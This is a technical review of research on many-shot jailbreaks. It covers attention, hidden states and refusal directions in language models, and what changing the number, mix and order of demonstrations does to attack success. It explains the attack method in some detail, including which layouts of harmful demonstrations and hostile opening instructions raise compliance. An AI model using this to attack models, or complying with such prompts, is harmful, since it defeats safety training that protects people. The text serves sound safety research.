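# Interpreting attention and hidden states in many-shot and other long-context jailbreaks

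## Many-shot jailbreaks and what can be read inside a model

A many-shot jailbreak gets a language model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. The attacker writes a long prompt containing many invented exchanges, called demonstrations or shots, in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and puts the real request, called the target request, at the end. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the models usually do so when the prompt contains few or no demonstrations, but with enough demonstrations they may answer. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed the attack working on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, which come from four developers.

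Many-shot jailbreaking needs a long context window, which is the largest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, which left space for only a few full-length demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth from there to 128,000 tokens, then 1 million, then 10 million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, describes tests with up to 256 demonstrations. Attackers had already tried the same method with a few examples, and Anil and colleagues judge that ordinary safety training is effective against that short version but not the long one.

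The usual explanation of why examples can undo safety training starts from in-context learning, which is a change in behaviour caused by examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training). For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word on the list. A many-shot jailbreak may be the same process, with examples of harmful answers instead of translations. Anil and colleagues report two findings that support this idea. Performance on harmless tasks improves with added examples along the same type of curve, a power law, as the jailbreak does. Further safety training also made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt held no demonstrations, but it did not slow the rate at which added demonstrations made one more likely. So training seems to set how likely a harmful answer is at the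 start, the demonstrations seem to have a separate effect, and the model's answer depends on which influence is larger.

The evidence from behaviour alone for that picture of a contest is fairly thin. Quite different processes can produce power laws, and Anil and colleagues claim only "some evidence" of a related mechanism. Two years later, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still said the mechanism "remains unexplained". *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports a competition between two groups of internal components, one supporting refusal and the other continuing the text, but it studied a different jailbreak, so it supports the contest picture only by analogy. Testing the picture on many-shot prompts requires examining the model's internals, which requires access to its weights.

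### One transformer layer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that layer, which can have tens of thousands of entries in large models.

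A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Write $x_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$ as it enters the layer. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, the layer does two things:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attention}_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block brings in information from other positions. The feedforward network (FFN) then transforms the result at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, making the hidden state a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream.

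An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query vector from the hidden state at $i$, and a key vector from the hidden state at every position up to and including $i$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of those vectors. This gives one score per position.
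3. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total.

Suppose an attention head can read three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 changes the weights to 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The first token's weight falls by more than a third, although its score is unchanged, because the weights must sum to 1. This matters in a prompt with tens of thousands of tokens, since the weight on any one token depends on every other token the head can read.

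Step 1 also applies a causal mask, which lets each token read only from itself and earlier tokens. In a many-shot prompt, the target request comes after the demonstrations, so it cannot change their hidden states. The feedforward network processes each position separately, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only if attention heads at later positions read from them, directly or through tokens in between.

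### Where a head reads and what it writes

The attention weights say where a head reads. They leave open what it does with what it finds there. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j\, W_V W_O$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are two learned matrices. The formula takes the hidden state at each position, transforms it with the matrices, scales it by the attention weight and adds up the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of this computation by their usual names. The query-key part produces the weights $a_{i,j}$, and the output-value part, $W_V W_O$, determines what the head writes into the hidden state at $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, since the query-key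 part no longer affects what gets copied once the weights are set.

The attention weights are easier to inspect than what the head writes. Anyone can plot the weights as a grid, called an attention map. What the head writes is a dense vector whose entries have no obvious meaning, and *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls this side "the opaque half". An attention map shows only one of the two factors in the formula. A head can put nearly all its weight on a token and still write almost nothing from it, if the matrices shrink that token's hidden state. This is one reason for the long dispute over whether attention explains behaviour.

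The additive design also makes it possible to measure a contest between components. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the final hidden state is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feedforward network and one for the original token vector. Ferrando and colleagues show how to divide the difference between two logits among these components. The same method could be applied to a token that would open a refusal and one that would open a compliant answer. There is a contest if some heads raise the refusal token's logit relative to the compliant token's, others lower it, and the balance shifts as demonstrations accumulate.

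However, these terms count only what each component adds directly to the output. A head in an early layer can also change what later heads read, and that indirect effect is counted in the later heads' terms. Elhage and colleagues did their detailed work on toy models with at most two attention layers and no feedforward networks, where such paths are few enough to list. The same algebra applies to a large chat model, but there are too many paths to follow them all.

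### The refusal direction

Hidden states have too many entries to read one by one, so researchers look for directions in the space that track something of interest. For refusal the standard recipe is a difference of means, which Ferrando and colleagues credit to Arditi and colleagues (2024). Collect one set of harmful instructions and one set of harmless ones. Record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position for each prompt, average within each set, and subtract:

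$$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless})$$

The vector $r$ points from the typical harmless prompt towards the typical harmful prompt that the model refuses. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$. The dot product of any hidden state with $\hat r$ is that state's projection, which measures how far the state lies along the refusal direction.

If hidden states had only two entries, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1), then $r$ would be (3, 4), with length 5, and $\hat r$ would be (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the harmless average to 1.4. A new request with hidden state (2, 3) projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, a little under halfway between them. If the same request has hidden state (3, 1) when it follows a run of demonstrations, its projection falls to 2.6, nearer the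 harmless average. The hidden state moved about 2.2 in total but only 1.0 along the refusal direction, so it can change a lot without moving far away from refusal.

Some studies, such as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), report the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $r$ instead of the projection. The cosine does not depend on the length of the hidden state, so a difference that looks large by projection can look small by cosine. In the example above, the two averages are 5 units apart by projection, but their cosines with $r$ are 0.990 and just under 1.000. Figures reported in one measure can't be converted directly into the other.

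Among the choices the recipe leaves open are which token to read and how to sort the prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B. It also sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, whereas the version above sorts them by whether they are harmful. On ordinary prompts the two sortings mostly agree, because a well-trained model refuses harmful requests. They disagree on a successful many-shot jailbreak, where the model answers a harmful request. If the projection falls in such a case, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may represent the harm and answer anyway. A direction built from prompts on which harm and refusal always went together cannot be used to distinguish these explanations.

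There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals over a missing capability or an unclear request. Yet shifting hidden states along these directions had similar effects, with much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. Treating refusal as a single direction is therefore a simplification, though probably an adequate one for harmful requests.

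### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on each layer's hidden states for safe and harmful prompts, then applied them to jailbreak prompts to see whether the probes classified these as safe or harmful. A probe can detect properties for which nobody has a known direction. But because the probe is itself trained, a good score may partly reflect what it learned from its training labels. One check is to retrain it on scrambled labels. If it does nearly as well, the first score meant little. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. Ferrando and colleagues state that high accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the information to make its prediction.

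The logit lens turns a hidden state from the middle of the model into a next-token prediction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training. Applying it at every layer shows roughly where a refusal or a compliant opening becomes the top prediction. He et al. note that it also works on the output of a single head. However, middle layers may not represent information in the same form as the final layer. In some models the lens returns implausible tokens, so researchers first fit a small transformation that converts the hidden state into the final layer's form.

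### Observing a quantity and changing it

Attention maps, projections, probes and the logit lens are all observations. The researcher runs the model, records something and compares the record with what the model did. An observation can show that a quantity moves together with refusal but leaves it open whether the quantity drives refusal, follows from it, or shares a cause with it. JailbreakLens is a fair example. Across seven jailbreak methods and five models, He and colleagues found a strong correlation between hidden states moving towards the safe side and shifts in the activity of key components. That is what one would expect if the components caused the movement, and also what one would expect if the prompt changed both. (Their "demonstration-based" attacks, incidentally, use fixed templates and not long runs of demonstrations.)

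In an intervention, researchers change an internal quantity and observe how the model's behaviour changes. The usual method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as a many-shot prompt and a control context, which matches it in length or format but lacks the harmful demonstrations. During the many-shot run, the researcher replaces one component's output with its value from the control run. If the model goes back to refusing, that component carried at least part of the effect. If the behaviour doesn't change, the component probably didn't matter much, at least on its own. Researchers can also test a direction by adding it to a hidden state or removing it from one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checked its refusal direction this way before using it for measurement.

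Interventions can also mislead. Setting an output to zero or adding noise can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce, and odd behaviour in that state is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Using values from a real run, as in the example, reduces that risk. Later components sometimes compensate for a disturbed one, an effect known as self-repair, so an important head can appear to have little effect. The result also depends on the comparison prompt. If it differs from the many-shot prompt in length as well as content, patching may restore refusal for reasons unrelated to the harmful demonstrations.

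There are four kinds of evidence on many-shot jailbreaks. Experiments that vary the demonstrations and count refusals establish that the prompt causes the change, but not which parts of the model produce it. Measurements of attention show which stretches of the prompt the heads attend to as the model reaches the target request. Measurements of hidden states track activation drift, the movement of a fixed request's hidden state as demonstrations are added before it. Interventions on heads and directions are rarer and take more work, but only they can show that a particular part of the model is responsible.

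## What changing the demonstrations does to behaviour

Any explanation of many-shot jailbreaking in terms of attention heads or hidden states has to be consistent with how behaviour changes when researchers change the demonstrations but not the model. The simplest change is to add more demonstrations. When Anil and colleagues went from 32 demonstrations to 128, the attack success rate on Claude 2.0 rose from 18% to 51% for deceptive content, from 8% to 64% for discrimination, from 12% to 40% for illegal or regulated goods, and from 4% to 29% for violent or hateful material. With eight demonstrations or fewer, it was about 1% or less in every category.

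### The power law

Success rates can sit near zero while something is already changing underneath. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model finds a particular harmful answer, whether or not it would actually write it. They used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of that probability. An NLL of 0 means the model is certain to give the answer, and larger values mean it is less likely to. Averaged over many target requests, the NLL followed a power law:

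$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the floor the curve approaches as $n$ grows.

Suppose $K$ is 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 11.3 (values chosen only for illustration). With 8 demonstrations the NLL is 11.3 / √8 ≈ 4, which is a probability of about 2%. With 32 it is about 2, or 14%, and with 128 it is about 1, or 37%. Every quadrupling of the demonstrations halves the NLL. The first halving takes 24 extra demonstrations and the second takes 96, so the attack keeps getting stronger, but each halving requires more added text than the last. These numbers suit a very short answer. For a long written answer the NLL is a sum over hundreds of tokens, and the measured values for harmful requests ran into the hundreds.

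The NLL can fall without the model being about to comply. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, measured both the NLL and the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B. The NLL fell steadily, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. One reason is that almost any text becomes easier to predict as the preceding context grows. The demonstrations could also lower the NLL by teaching the model the style and layout of the harmful answers, without making it more likely to begin one. The power law is good evidence that the model learns something from the demonstrations, but weaker evidence about what it learns.

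The formula also gives a precise way to describe what safety training changes. With $K$ at 0, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line whose intercept depends on $C$ and whose slope depends on $\alpha$. In the experiments of Anil and colleagues, safety training raised the line without changing its slope. If training doubled $C$ in the example above, the probability at 8 demonstrations would drop from 2% to 0.03%, but an attacker could bring it back to 2% by using four times as many demonstrations (32).

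Training on the attack itself did no better. Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly after up to ten demonstrations, once with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and once with reinforcement learning (training on scored answers). In tests that went beyond ten demonstrations, the training had again raised the intercept but had not changed the slope. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes, so the attack needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of success.

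### Training that did flatten the curve

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations, some number-sequence puzzles, and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. They then tested it on four sets of attacks with up to 48 demonstrations. On three sets the NLL no longer fell as demonstrations accumulated, and on the fourth it still fell, but more slowly than before fine-tuning.

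Fine-tuning also changed the model's behaviour. On one set of harmful requests, with 48 demonstrations, two AI judges rated about 55% of the original model's answers appropriate, compared with 98% of the fine-tuned model's. On a set where the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the user, the figures were about 4% and at least 97%.

The two teams trained on attacks of very different lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 (65 for the insults) and tested on up to 48, so their tests stayed within the training range. They attribute their result instead to the half of their training attacks in which invented labels replaced the standard markers of who is speaking. Without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Both explanations are plausible, and tests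 with several hundred demonstrations would help to separate them. On the set where a slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks would begin to succeed against the fine-tuned model at roughly 256 demonstrations. They did not test a prompt that long because they took the model's limit to be 8,192 tokens, although Kim and colleagues ran the same model on up to 128,000.

Their fine-tuned model could still learn from examples, and did as well as the original on a task that required working out a rule from the prompt. Anil and colleagues worried that if one mechanism serves both the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning, suppressing the first will damage the second. At least on this model and this task, fine-tuning reduced the jailbreak without that damage. The model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether the fine-tuning weakened the influence of harmful examples specifically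 or taught the model to recognise the layout of an attack and refuse.

### Harmful and harmless demonstrations

A long run of harmful demonstrations shows the model several things at once. It contains many examples of an assistant doing as it is asked, many examples of an assistant answering *harmful* requests, and a great deal of text. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the first two by mixing harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which a user asks an ordinary question and the assistant helps. They compared three hypotheses:

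- Total count: the model learns that the assistant complies, so only the total number of demonstrations matters.
- Harmful count: the model already helps with ordinary requests, so harmless demonstrations tell it nothing new and only the number of harmful ones matters.
- Joint count: both numbers matter. Harmless demonstrations may add to the effect of the harmful ones (amplification) or work against it (dilution).

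The experiments used four models and 1,404 harmful target requests from three public test sets. Each request ran twice under every condition, with different randomly chosen demonstrations. A classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The results are therefore compliance rates that count every answer not labelled a refusal, including vague or useless ones.

Dai and Patel tested whether compliance depends only on the total number of demonstrations by holding that number fixed and varying the harmful share from none to all. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total from 4 to 128. The same held when the harmless demonstrations came from harmful requests rewritten to be safe with the same sentence structure. It also held when they came from safe questions that sound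 borderline, except in OLMo-3.1-32B with only four demonstrations. Topic, style and length therefore do not explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to demonstrations of any kind. With the rewritten requests, its compliance did not vary significantly with the harmful share at any total, so the paper's claim that all four models distinguish harmful from harmless demonstrations is weakly supported for this model.

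To choose between the other two hypotheses, they held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

$P$ is the probability of compliance, $N_h$ the number of harmful demonstrations and $N_b$ the number of harmless (benign) ones. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal. If $\beta_2$ is near zero, harmless demonstrations make little difference. A negative value indicates dilution, and a positive value indicates amplification.

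The fourth column of the table converts $\beta_2$ into the effect of going from 0 to 31 harmless demonstrations, assuming natural logarithms. The logarithm of 32 is 3.47, so the change in log-odds for Gemma-4-31B is 3.47 × −0.201 = −0.70, which multiplies the odds by 0.50.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 | Dilution |
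| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 | None detected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 | Slight amplification |

Dilution is substantial in the first two models. In Gemma-4-31B, it would lower an even chance of compliance to about one in three. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but small. With about 42,000 observations, even a very small effect can be significant.

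By default, the harmless demonstrations came before the harmful ones, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the target request. Greater distance therefore cannot explain the dilution. Dai and Patel suggest instead that ordinary helpful exchanges strengthen the model's representation of itself as a helpful and harmless assistant, but their experiments do not test this. A simpler possibility is that the harmful demonstrations become a smaller share of the prompt, although this does not explain why OLMo-3.1-32B shows no dilution.

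OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when its indifference to harmless demonstrations appeared. After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, meaning that 31 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of answering a harmful request by about 38%. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, $\beta_2$ was −0.011. After the final stage, reinforcement learning, it was −0.012. A general readiness to cooperate seems to carry over to harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but not after preference optimisation. In the abstract, Dai and Patel call preference optimisation "the critical training stage", but in summing up the OLMo results they write only that it coincides with the shift. The weaker claim is safer, because this is one family of models and its developers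 may have changed the training data between stages along with the method.

### Order and format

The position of the harmful demonstrations also affects compliance. Dai and Patel compared five orders of 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations. In the three susceptible models, compliance was highest when the harmful block came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful block came first or in the middle. The difference between putting the harmful block last and putting it first was about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. In GPT-OSS-20B, order changed compliance by no more than 2 points.

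Putting the harmful block first gave nearly the same result as putting it in the middle, even though the middle is closer to the target request. Compliance seems to depend on whether any harmful demonstrations are near the end. The pattern weakened when most demonstrations were harmful. With 48 harmful and 16 harmless demonstrations, Gemma-4-31B complied slightly more often with the alternating order (73%) than with the harmful block last (68%), presumably because the alternating order also put harmful examples near the end.

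The results of two defences that Anil and colleagues tried on Claude 2.0 fit this recency effect. Placing 20 examples of refusals before an attack with 205 demonstrations lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing a written warning both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. The refusals came at the start of a very long prompt, far from the target request, whereas part of the warning came directly after the request. But a warning is also a different kind of text from an example, so position may explain only part of the difference.

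Dai and Patel also tested whether a model can pick up one pattern from the demonstrations and reject another. They began every demonstrated answer with the same short phrase, then checked separately whether the model copied the phrase and whether it complied. Llama-3.1-8B copied a neutral opening in 87% of its refusals. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, it copied the phrase at close to its highest rate, yet its compliance rate, measured without any fixed opening, was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. This model evidently imitates the demonstrations even when it refuses, which contradicts the theory that refusal works by preventing the model from using them.

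Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, copied an opening that signalled willingness in 52% of the answers where it complied and 0.1% of those where it refused. Dai and Patel infer that a decision to refuse overrides everything the model has picked up from the prompt. Gemma may instead have a fixed way of starting a refusal, which leaves no room for a copied phrase whatever the model has picked up. Hidden states could help distinguish these explanations, because under the second, the copied format could still be present in them during a refusal.

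### Length against content

Kim and colleagues concluded that an attack's success depended mainly on context length and hardly at all on content, which is almost the opposite of what Dai and Patel concluded. They tested several sizes of Llama and Qwen models from 2024, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens filled with harmful demonstrations, harmless ones, a mixture, essays, or meaningless placeholder text.

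Their best evidence comes from varying the number of demonstrations while keeping the total length the same. At the full 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B answered 88% of target requests after 128 long demonstrations, 85% after 512 medium ones and 80% after 2,048 short ones. For this model, then, a sixteenfold change in the number of demonstrations made little difference. However, all of this text was harmful, so keeping the length the same also kept the amount of harmful text the same, and the result doesn't show that length is what matters.

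The comparison between kinds of text is the more direct test, and the detailed results give less support to the headline than one would expect. These are the attack success rates at about 128,000 tokens for the two models on which harmful demonstrations worked best:

| Text filling the prompt | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 68% | 50% |
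| Harmless demonstrations | 33% | 71% |
| Meaningless text laid out as questions and answers | 76% | 10% |
| Meaningless continuous text | 95% | 18% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% |

At the same length, success ranged from 15% to 95% in one model and from 10% to 87% in the other. Harmless filler sometimes worked as well as harmful demonstrations, but which filler worked depended on the model. On the other four main models, 512 harmful demonstrations succeeded between 0% and 14% of the time. If length were the main cause, success rates would vary much less within each model and differ less between models.

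Several differences in design help to explain why the two studies disagree. The most important is probably the instruction at the start of the prompt. In all their comparisons between kinds of text, Kim and colleagues began the prompt by telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. This instruction was itself a jailbreak attempt, and without any demonstrations it got harmful answers from Qwen2.5-14B to 36% of requests. The comparisons therefore show how filler strengthens or weakens an existing attack. With a neutral instruction, they tested only harmful demonstrations. Those had almost no effect on any of the six models up to 64 demonstrations, but at 512 they succeeded on 92% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B, 78% with Llama-3.1-70B and 22% or fewer with the rest. Kim and colleagues did not test whether harmless filler can break a model's refusals without a hostile instruction.

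The studies also tested different ranges of prompt length. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so their longest prompts held at most about 64,000 tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, attacks with harmful demonstrations succeeded 4% of the time at that length and 85% of the time at twice that length. If safety behaviour breaks down near a model's maximum context length, Dai and Patel's prompts may have been too short to show it. Both findings could then be true, with the content of the demonstrations determining whether attacks succeed at moderate lengths and length having a separate effect near the limit.

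Kim and colleagues kept only 50 target requests, after discarding any that the models they screened would answer under a neutral instruction. This makes a success unambiguous, but the starting rate under a neutral instruction is then about zero, so it cannot fall further and dilution would not show up. With 50 requests, the margin of error is also about 14 points either way when the true rate is near 50%. The small error bars in the paper come from reshuffling the demonstrations and do not include this uncertainty. Most of the gaps in the table are too big to be noise, but differences of a few points mean little.

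How answers were scored explains less of the difference between the two studies' results than the names of their measures suggest. Kim and colleagues report attack success, and Dai and Patel report non-refusal. But Kim and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, which is close to what Dai and Patel's classifier did.

Three of the studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and their results are hard to reconcile. Dai and Patel found that compliance was 17 points higher with 64 demonstrations, three-quarters of them harmful, than with none. Ackerman and Panickssery used 48 harmful demonstrations, and their judges rated about 45% of answers on one request set inappropriate. Kim and colleagues used a neutral instruction and recorded no successful attacks at any number of demonstrations from 1 to 512. Their stricter selection of requests must account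 for part of the difference, and the markers around each turn may account for more. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the model's real speaker markers with invented ones, the original model gave appropriate answers 99% to 100% of the time on three of their four sets. If Kim and colleagues sent their demonstrations as plain text with speaker labels, as their description suggests, the model may never have treated the answers in them as its own.

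A smaller disagreement is over the topic of the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination alone did not help elicit deceptive content, while demonstrations on a broad mix of other topics did. Kim and colleagues found that topic made no consistent difference. They suggest that the models may already have been familiar with their demonstrations, which came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. The discrimination prompts were also long, so their failure is still evidence against length as the main cause.

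### Why more demonstrations sometimes mean less success

Kim and colleagues often saw attack success rise as the first demonstrations were added, then fall, and in some models rise again near the maximum length. This conflicts with the power law, which predicts that adding demonstrations always helps the attacker. With the most hostile of their three instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered 87% of requests with no demonstrations, 91% with two, 21% with eight and 2% with 32. They tentatively link the decline to earlier findings that models handle long contexts worse than short ones and make poor use of material in the middle.

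A more specific explanation is that the hostile instruction loses influence as demonstrations are added. The instruction sits at the start of the prompt, so each added demonstration puts more text between it and the target request. This would explain why there is almost no early peak, and so almost no fall, under the neutral instruction. It also fits the recency effect in Dai and Patel's experiments.

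Distance alone can't explain the decline, because the kind of text changes how soon it comes. With eight harmful demonstrations and the milder of the two hostile instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered 4% of requests. With eight harmless ones of about the same length, it answered 90%, and success did not collapse until there were more than 64. Harmful demonstrations seem to make the model more likely to refuse here. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, which could have had that effect. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in Llama-3.1-8B. Before instruction training, harmful demonstrations made that model more vulnerable and harmless ones did not. The instruction-trained version resisted harmful demonstrations better and harmless ones worse.

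Harmful demonstrations can therefore raise compliance by giving the model examples to imitate, or lower it by signalling an attack. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model's training and on the rest of the prompt. In Dai and Patel's experiments, which had no hostile instruction, a larger share of harmful demonstrations raised compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, so the warning effect was not the stronger one there. Their results also show a second kind of decline in compliance. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, that model complied with under 25% of target requests in every order for which they give a figure, against 34% with no demonstrations. Neither the power law nor a simple effect of length predicts that a prompt with 16 examples of harmful compliance could make a model safer than a prompt with no demonstrations.

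### How susceptible recent models are

Newer models are not uniformly safer. Gemma-4-31B, which Google released in 2026, was among the most easily swayed in Dai and Patel's tests. 64 mixed demonstrations raised its compliance rate by 34 to 42 points. The compliance rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, stayed close to its starting level of 10% with up to 128 demonstrations. At least up to the lengths they tested, it withstood far more demonstrations than the older models in Anil and colleagues' tests. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained it to resist long runs of harmful demonstrations.

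None of these four studies tested the closed commercial models of 2026, and the closed models they did test date from 2024 or earlier. Kim and colleagues left out most closed models because built-in filters interfere with measuring the model itself. Anil and colleagues note that the basic attack needs API access, since chat products do not let users insert invented past exchanges. A product can therefore be harder to attack even when its model is susceptible, so a product's resistance is weak evidence about the model itself.

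## Measuring attention across a long prompt

Demonstrations can reach the answer only through attention, so an obvious measurement is how much attention each part of the prompt receives. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head produces its own attention map. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each map holds about 50 million weights after the causal mask, or about 51 billion across all heads. These are too many to examine individually, so researchers have to choose which weights to sum and which to average.

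### The look-back score

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, reduce the maps to a short list of numbers in three steps:

1. They average the maps over all heads and layers. This leaves one map, in which $A_{k,q}$ is the average weight from token $k$ to token $q$.
2. They divide the prompt into segments, one for each demonstration and one for the target request, and add up the weights that run from the tokens of segment $i$ to those of segment $j$.
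3. They divide each sum by $L_i$, the number of tokens in segment $i$.

$$S_{i,j} = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k \in i}\,\sum_{q \in j} A_{k,q}$$

The result, $S_{i,j}$, is the share of attention that an average token in segment $i$ gives to segment $j$. The look-back score, which Ma and colleagues call the reference score, is the share that goes to all earlier segments together:

$$R_i = 1 - S_{i,i}$$

Suppose a prompt has two segments of two tokens each. The third token's attention weights on the first three tokens are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the fourth token's weights on all four are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The first segment then gets 0.6 from the third token and 0.4 from the fourth, so $R_2$ is their average, 0.5.

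On Llama-3.1-8B with 32 demonstrations, Ma and colleagues found that look-back rises from one demonstration to the next and levels off near the 24th. They suggest that the rise may explain why more demonstrations help the attacker, and that the plateau may explain why the gains shrink. Their own attack results fit the plateau poorly, because success kept rising well after look-back had levelled off. On 520 harmful requests, the standard attack succeeded against the same model 16% of the time with 16 demonstrations, 32% with 32 and 45% with 64, then fell to 42% with 128. They counted a success if any of three attempts worked.

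Only the 33rd point on the curve shows how the model processes the target request. The first 32 show how it processes the demonstrations, because the causal mask prevents each score from depending on later text. The score for the tenth demonstration, for example, depends only on the first ten.

In ordinary many-shot learning, attention between demonstrations matters only up to a point. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), each demonstration could attend only to others in its own block, while the final question could attend to every demonstration. On Banking-77, a classification task, blocks of 50 demonstrations kept 95% of the performance with full attention, while performance fell close to zero with blocks of fewer than 10. If many-shot jailbreaks work the same way, attention among 32 demonstrations could matter, but the benefit of several hundred must come mostly from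 the target request attending to them directly.

### What attention would look like if content made no difference

A rise followed by a plateau is evidence about harmful demonstrations only if ordinary text would not produce the same curve. A simple null model tests this. Its calculation follows from the definition of the score and does not come from Ma and colleagues' paper or any other.

Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, and the segments are long and equal in length. A token that lies a fraction $u$ of the way through segment $i$ can read $i-1+u$ segments of text, and $i-1$ of those are earlier segments. Averaging over the whole segment gives

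$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{i-1}{i-1+u}\,du = (i-1)\,\ln\frac{i}{i-1}$$

In the second column of the table, look-back climbs steeply and then flattens, even though this imaginary model's attention does not depend on content. Look-back rises because earlier segments make up a larger share of the text available to later ones. The second segment has one earlier segment to read from, and the 24th has 23.

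| Segment | Even attention | Attention falling with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 33 (target request) | 0.98 | 0.46 |

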